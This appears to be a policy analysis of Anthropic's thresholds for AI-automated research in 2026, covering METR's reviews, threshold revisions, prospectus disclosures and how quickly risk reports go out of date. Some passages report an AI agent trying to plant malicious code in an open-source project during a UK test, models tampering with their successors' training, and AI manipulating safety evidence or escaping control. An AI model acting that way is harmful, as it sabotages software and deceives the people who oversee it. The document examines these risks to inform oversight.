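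Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, estimates that doubling the pace initially requires a four- to ninefold increase in labour, rising to perhaps tenfold once faster research has used up the easier improvements. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, twelvefold, from internal models. But METR has found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to surveys about such gains, so the match is weak evidence.

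### METR's objections in May

Anthropic's February risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low" for Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. The rating relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

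A more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI could do research entirely on its own. This was the case that mattered in November, when Anthropic met the threshold because of the pace of progress, even though its newest model still did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because it had since done its own testing of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. METR recommended that Anthropic use a larger survey with more fine-grained answers, and report indicators that would show acceleration earlier.

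### The July revision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect one week before the cut-off date for the August risk report and made the threshold harder to meet. The April wording required the pace to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The July wording also requires it to be double the fastest pace the company had observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Further acceleration now has to be likely, not just possible, as in April.

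These changes can determine whether a company meets the threshold. Suppose Larch's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of ability. Improvements have since become harder to find, so without AI the models would now gain only 6. With AI, they gain 13. That is more than twice 6, so Larch could meet the April version, but it is only 1.3 times 10, so Larch does not meet the July version.

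Anthropic says it made the change so that the threshold would capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI at an increasing speed. If AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same pace. That is a fair argument about speed, but it leaves out the danger that a company's staff could lose track of how their own models work. This could happen at Larch, where more than half of progress now comes from AI, even if the index rises no faster than before.

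The company described the February-to-April change mainly as a clarification, and admitted in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its changelog lets readers check each revision, which is much better than changing the wording silently. But because the company raised the threshold a week before the date on which it measured itself, readers will suspect it of avoiding the threshold, whatever its reasons.

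### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic reported in August that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems, according to Benzinga. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

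METR saw the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. The public statement was therefore true, but few readers would have guessed from it that the factor was only 1.5 percent short of a doubling. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic could easily have written "close to 2" instead.

In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. METR's finding would have been hard to reconcile with version 2.1, which required Anthropic to show that a crossing was unlikely.

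Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's broader assessment, which covered the period up to October, put Anthropic's pace at roughly twice the earlier one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the main uncertainties:

- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks.
- It falls to 1.4 if they include models from other companies.
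- Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

METR concluded with more confidence that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It had access to private data, but wrote that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained uncertain.

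The wording of the threshold adds to the difficulty, because progress can be twice as fast as in the past without being twice as fast as it would be today without AI. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so the actual pace is about 1.7 times what it would have been. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts AI's contribution at 1.7.

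Version 3.4 calls for a doubling on both comparisons, which suggests that Anthropic had not met the threshold. But it also requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, a condition that would add almost nothing if the pace already had to be twice what it would be without AI. Cotra compared the current pace with the fastest pace before AI contributed much, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The text supports both readings, so people who accept the same numbers could still disagree about whether Anthropic crossed it.

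### Three versions of a prospectus

A company must file a prospectus telling investors about the risks before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its first version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and followed it a week later with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner traced how the company's account of its own acceleration changed across these filings and a second amendment.

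| Date | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had already failed to identify one in time, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
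| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the final determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card and the second amendment can both be true, despite seeming to contradict each other, because the card assesses one model while the amendment concerns the company's rate of progress, including models it has yet to finish. The February wording applied the threshold to a single model. Since April, a company-wide trend has been enough to cross it, so a reader who checks only the system cards can miss that the threshold has been crossed.

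Two days after the second amendment, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic updated the policy page on 2 December, 22 days after the filing. By contrast, OpenAI announced in a dedicated public post that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities.

Anthropic had a good reason to put the finding in the prospectus, since investors about to buy shares needed to know about it. But faster AI progress would affect many people who will never read a prospectus. Adding a dated line to the policy page on 10 November would have taken almost no effort and would have reached regulators, researchers and journalists.

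### A crossing that rests on a forecast

Anthropic's best defence is that waiting for measurements would have been worse. It told investors that much of the available evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Benchmark scores, for example, reflect research that is already over. Anthropic had also admitted missing an acceleration once before, and a company in that position should act on what it expects.

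Anthropic's policy already allowed for this approach. Version 2.1 counted a "projected" increase as well as an observed one, and the wording since April has been "observe or expect". Anthropic made the more cautious choice by declaring the threshold met before the models had clearly met it.

Outsiders cannot check the forecast, however. The second amendment does not identify the models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Zinner points out that METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not communicate because of Anthropic's redactions.

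This forecast counted only partly against the company, since investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding up. That weakens one reason readers may have for trusting it. A developer that wanted to avoid a threshold could also predict a slowdown, and nobody outside could object until the next models appeared.

Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the factor it expects and when it expects to reach it. Competitors would learn nothing about its methods from these two numbers, and anyone could compare them with the company's later results.

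### What the crossing required

The threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.4, the company plans to do the following at this level:

- Complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.
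- Assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings.
- Become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bounty programmes combined.
- Report on all of this, with review by at least one outside party.

Williams and Freund describe these as goals from Anthropic's safety roadmap, which the company has committed to pursue. Anthropic had started the security research by April. Version 2.1 had been stricter at its upper level, where it required at least security against theft by states.

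Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. A developer should show that even malicious insiders with the fullest access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. It should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence in its safety assessments. This warning applies to Anthropic's own plan to use AI to search its logs for misconduct by AI, because the company has to consider whether it can trust the results.

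Applying the threshold to trends instead of individual models also left a gap in the rules. Anthropic guarantees a full outside review only when a model has crossed this threshold. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses much greater risks than those it has already analysed. Neither rule clearly applies when the company meets the threshold through its expected rate of progress but says that its newest model has not crossed it.

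Anthropic's plan for this level includes outside review, so the company may well arrange one anyway. In the second amendment, it told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of the finding, and that it would publish more. It would have been better to work out those implications before reaching the threshold, since doing so is the main reason for setting one in advance.

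### The critics and the halt to releases

Lifland and his fellow forecasters responded quickly to METR's findings, calculating that AI was already speeding up research as much as their scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted for five months later. They all now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, Anthropic may have only months to finish the safeguards it has planned for this threshold.

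On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement. According to the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that such systems might escape human control or put too much power in a few hands. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. The share sale raised more than $81 billion.

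The critics' charge concerns the same development the threshold is meant to detect. Anthropic's usual argument against pausing alone is weaker here than for most dangers, because Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace. But the critics have not shown that a halt by Anthropic alone would slow the other companies.

According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay published on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic's policy did not require the pause, although since April it has stated that the company may pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

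Halting releases protects the public from misuse of the newest models but does little to slow automated research. A model that Anthropic's staff use to build its successor speeds up their work whether or not customers can buy it. Serving fewer customers could also leave the company more computing power for research.

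## Keeping reports current as capabilities change

On 5 November 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic's conclusions about automated research by its July models. Cotra noted that Anthropic had told investors earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the relevant threshold. Even if the review was right about every July model, readers might have learned little from it about the models Anthropic was using by November. METR's companion study extended into October, but most of its key evidence was redacted.

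Risk reports are hard to keep current partly because reviews are slow, but also because different parts of a report go out of date at different speeds, and some are already wrong when it comes out.

### What goes out of date

The list of models is usually the first part of a report to go out of date. Anthropic's August risk report described the company as of 15 July and came out on 14 August, 30 days later, which is the longest delay Anthropic allows. By 9 November the company had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions after the Mythos 5 in the report. A report can also include models that have not been fully tested. According to The Next Web, Model 2, the unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed in August, had not been through all the tests the company runs before a release.

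Test results can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and measured Claude Opus 4.5 again. The upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. A report that still quotes the first measurement gives readers a much less precise estimate than the one now available.

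Tests also become less informative as models improve. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026. People could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which it achieved with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard set-up, so the test can still register some improvement with that set-up. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but tests that developers use for safety decisions have become less informative too. Anthropic's clearest tests for automated research no longer register improvements in its models.

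Threat models become outdated when risks appear outside the settings they focus on. In its policy that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic expected near-term sabotage by AI systems to mostly involve models used inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors. Less than three weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a test in which models attacked real targets on the open internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. No successor model was involved, yet the test results were the main reason Anthropic raised its misalignment rating.

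A developer can change what a threshold means without renaming it. For example, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make these weapons. By August, it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

The most serious error was in the description of safeguards. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models to help train them. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem, so nobody could find flagged conversations without going back to the transcripts.

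Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search those transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about the conversations, but less so about how well Anthropic knows its own systems. The company acknowledged an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

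The gap lasted eleven months, but the public learned of it only on 14 August, about 15 months after it began. In between, Anthropic published its February risk report, in which it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and even a careful reader could not have spotted the mistake.

### The rules for updating

| Document | Regular schedule | What requires an earlier update |
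|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report | Every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research (within 30 days) |
| California, safety framework | Review at least once a year | A material change, which the developer must publish and justify within 30 days |
| California, transparency report | None | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
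| California, confidential summary on internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | None |
| EU Code, safety framework | Assessment at least every 12 months | Reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate |
| EU Code, model report | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds |
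| Hiroshima questionnaire | Yearly invitation | None |

Most of these rules deal with new models, which are the easiest change to notice. Anthropic's rules for updates between reports do not mention failed safeguards. The company generally discloses such failures in its next risk report, which helps explain why four months passed between the end of the filter gap and its disclosure. The obvious remedy is to require a short notice within 30 days of closing any serious gap. Attackers could no longer use the information once the gap was closed, and the main drawback would be embarrassment.

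The EU Code handles this better. A company that discovers its filters were off for eleven months would have good reason to doubt its earlier case for accepting the risk, so it would have to update its model report. But that update goes to the AI Office, and the public might not see any of it.

The yearly Hiroshima schedule is too slow for reporting on current models. Anthropic (2025) published its answers on 22 April 2025 and labelled them "Reporting period: 2025", although more than half of the year remained. Yearly answers are adequate for questions such as who approves a release, because these arrangements change slowly. The OECD designed the questionnaire mainly to cover practices and policies.

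### How far behind a report falls

METR's data give a rough idea of what these delays mean. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on their largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the newest models will have outgrown those in a report that is m months old by a factor of

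2^(m ÷ 3.6)

| Age of the information | Factor by which the report trails |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 |
| 7 months | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 10 |

The seven-month row is the worst case under Anthropic's rules, because a risk report can be 30 days out of date when it appears and remain the latest one for six months. If the strongest model in the report could handle a 10-hour task, the newest models might be handling 38-hour tasks by the time the next report came out. With a report every three months, the worst case would be a four-month gap, in which task length might grow by a factor of 2.2.

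Outside reviews add further delay. METR's November review appeared 113 days after the 15 July coverage date, or about one doubling. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the misalignment chapter 97 days after that date, a growth factor of 1.8. Under Anthropic's policy, a full review should be public within 30 days of the reviewer receiving the report. On that schedule, a review of the August report would have come out around 20 September, about two months after the coverage date, a growth factor of roughly 1.5.

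A faster review would probably have been shallower. METR's study of Anthropic's research pace involved eleven weeks of interviews and private data, and no reviewer could fit that into 30 days. A short review on time, followed by a longer one, would serve readers better than either alone, though METR would have to do much of the work twice.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's first estimate, from March 2025, was a doubling every seven months. Anyone who designed a yearly reporting cycle around that estimate would have expected a year-old report to trail by a factor of 3.3, about a third of the current figure.

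### Why task length is a rough guide to risk

Risk does not rise in proportion to task length. Larch's fraudsters need a model that can hold a convincing phone conversation for ten minutes. Beyond that, the ability to work alone for a week adds little to this fraud, though it might let the gang automate the laundering as well. For biological weapons, the obstacle may be laboratory skill or access to materials, neither of which METR's software tasks measure. Risk can also jump with little change in task length if a model can now do the one step that used to stop most attackers.

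The measurements themselves are imprecise. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and warned that its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting a different but reasonable curve could lower recent models' time horizons by up to 35 percent. METR had also timed human testers on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others take people. The error in a single measurement can therefore be as large as the delay in METR's November review. The trend is more reliable than any single model's estimate because it draws on many models.

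A tool that succeeds half the time is also more useful to some attackers than to others. A fraudster can try the next customer after a failure, but someone with one chance to break into a guarded system needs a much more reliable tool.

Models also do better where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A threat that depends on judgment may therefore be growing more slowly than the doubling time suggests.

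Naam (2026) makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared extrapolations from METR's measurements with data on the tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The lag calculation uses only the rate of growth, so a constant gap would not affect it. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, reports on messy real-world work go out of date more slowly than the table suggests.

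The table shows that a yearly report is too old to describe the strongest models, even if the true doubling time is twice as long. It does not measure how much more harm those models could do.

### Triggers, margins and early warnings

A company can update its reports when capabilities improve instead of on a fixed schedule. Anthropic's earlier policies called for a new assessment when a model reached four times the effective training compute of the last one assessed. At the company's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, a fourfold increase would take a little less than five months, or less time if progress sped up. Its current policy calls for one when a model is "significantly more capable", and staff decide whether a model meets that description.

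A capability trigger works only if the company's tests can measure the gain. A test that models have already mastered will show none, so a company could cross its trigger without noticing. It therefore needs a deadline as well, with an update due at the trigger or the deadline, whichever comes first. This takes staff time, and the work will tend to pile up just before a release, when staff are busiest.

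Safety margins allow for progress between assessments. Suppose Larch decides that a model able to complete 40-hour tasks could run a whole fraud campaign alone, and that it reassesses its models every six months. The length of the tasks models can complete may grow by a factor of 3.2 in that time, so Larch should act when a model can complete tasks of about 12.6 hours. If measurements could be off by a factor of two, it should act at 6.3 hours. With the same allowance for error, it would have to act at two hours if it reassessed only once a year.

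A margin that wide would put heavy restrictions on models that could not run a fraud campaign, and Larch's honest customers would face refused requests and identity checks. Testing more often lets a company use a narrower margin. For a developer with many customers, extra tests are probably less of a burden than a wide margin.

Early warning thresholds give staff time to build safeguards before a model needs them. If Larch needs four months to build a new filter, it should start when its models reach about 18.5 hours, a little under half of the 40-hour limit. Larch may sometimes build a filter it never uses, and staff who see several false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Warnings also have to arrive in time. Readers learned only in November that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, which gave them little advance notice.

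### Change logs, live pages and annexes

When a company revises a document, readers need to know what changed. Anthropic lists changes to its policy in a change log and keeps old versions of its safety roadmap online. This takes little effort, but a change log can show that a threshold changed without showing whether the change was justified.

Revisions also make work for reviewers. In May, METR published two versions of its review of the February risk report because Anthropic was revising the report in response. The second version covered the changes METR expected, and METR promised a third if the published text differed from them in a way that mattered. Readers can also miss a correction that appears only in a later document. In August, Anthropic corrected its February rating for known weapons, and readers who open the February report need a notice there.

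A company can go further and update a public page whenever something changes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is updated this way as new measurements are made. But METR warns that it may take a while to measure a new model, or skip it entirely, because it has too few staff. If a recent model is missing from the page, readers could wrongly conclude that nothing important has come out.

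Companies can also change live pages at any time, which leaves readers no fixed text to hold them to. Anthropic relied on its Transparency Hub for its Hiroshima answers, but the Hub's listed date of last update was 23 July 2026, more than a year after those answers. Anthropic could solve this by keeping a dated copy of every version.

More frequent reports also take readers more time. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of risk reports and has come to value them, but he points out that each one means another 186 pages, almost all new. Few people will read four reports of that length a year. A company could publish a short statement every month on which models, ratings and safeguards had changed, and the full argument every six months.

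Lawmakers can keep general duties in a statute and put the technical details in an annex that an agency can change more quickly. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows the Commission to adjust the compute threshold above which a model falls under the strictest rules. California may need similar flexibility, since Ziosi and co-authors expect in a Carnegie report that the state will have to respond to AI that could fully automate AI research.

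Fewer people scrutinise an annex than a law, but the details in an annex often decide what a rule means. A company that moved the names of its tests into an annex could replace a test that was no longer useful in a day. If it also moved its pass marks there, staff could loosen them without asking the board. The names of tests should go in the annex, but any number that triggers a safeguard should stay in the main policy.

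### Moving the line

A company that never revises its thresholds will end up with some that are no longer useful. A threshold that every current model crosses can't help anyone decide which model needs more protection, and if a threshold's wording is vague, staff will argue about it each time they apply it. But the company learns most about a threshold's faults when a model comes close to it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from moving the threshold.

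The novel weapons threshold shows how hard it is to tell these motives apart. The old wording, "significantly help", is vague, and a search engine could arguably meet it. The new wording, "functionally substitute" for a scarce expert, is more specific and describes a more serious danger. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers, while finding that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but it made the change when, on a plain reading, the old wording would have covered those models.

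Outsiders know both facts because the company, to its credit, published them. Its policy also says the company will try not to make a goal in its safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it. This useful restraint applies only to the roadmap, not to changes in the policy itself, including the thresholds. Those changes require the board's approval and a published record, but no advance notice. California's rule is even looser, because it gives a developer up to 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it.

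A fairer rule would let a company tighten a threshold immediately but require it to announce any loosening 90 days ahead, with the old threshold applying in the meantime. This would sometimes delay the correction of a real mistake, but the burden would fall mostly on the company, because a threshold that is too strict leads to unnecessary safeguards. The harder problem is that people may disagree about whether a change tightens or loosens a threshold.

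Suppose Larch lowers its threshold from a tripling of novices' success to a doubling, which looks stricter. It also replaces the search engine in its baseline with last year's chatbots, reasoning that nobody commits fraud with a search engine any more. In its trial, 18 of 30 volunteers succeeded with Larch 4 and five with the search engine. If 10 succeed with last year's chatbots, the results are as follows.

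| Threshold | Baseline | Uplift | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 3 times | Search engine, 5 of 30 | 3.6 | Yes |
| New: 2 times | Last year's chatbots, 10 of 30 | 1.8 | No |

Both changes sound reasonable, and together they release Larch from its duty to add safeguards. A change log would list them accurately, but few readers would see the effect. Larch could make it obvious by applying the old and new thresholds to the same model and publishing both results. Any company could do this each time it revises a threshold, with little effort as long as the old test still works. Companies need to make the comparison before models reach the top score on the old test, because they can't make it afterward.
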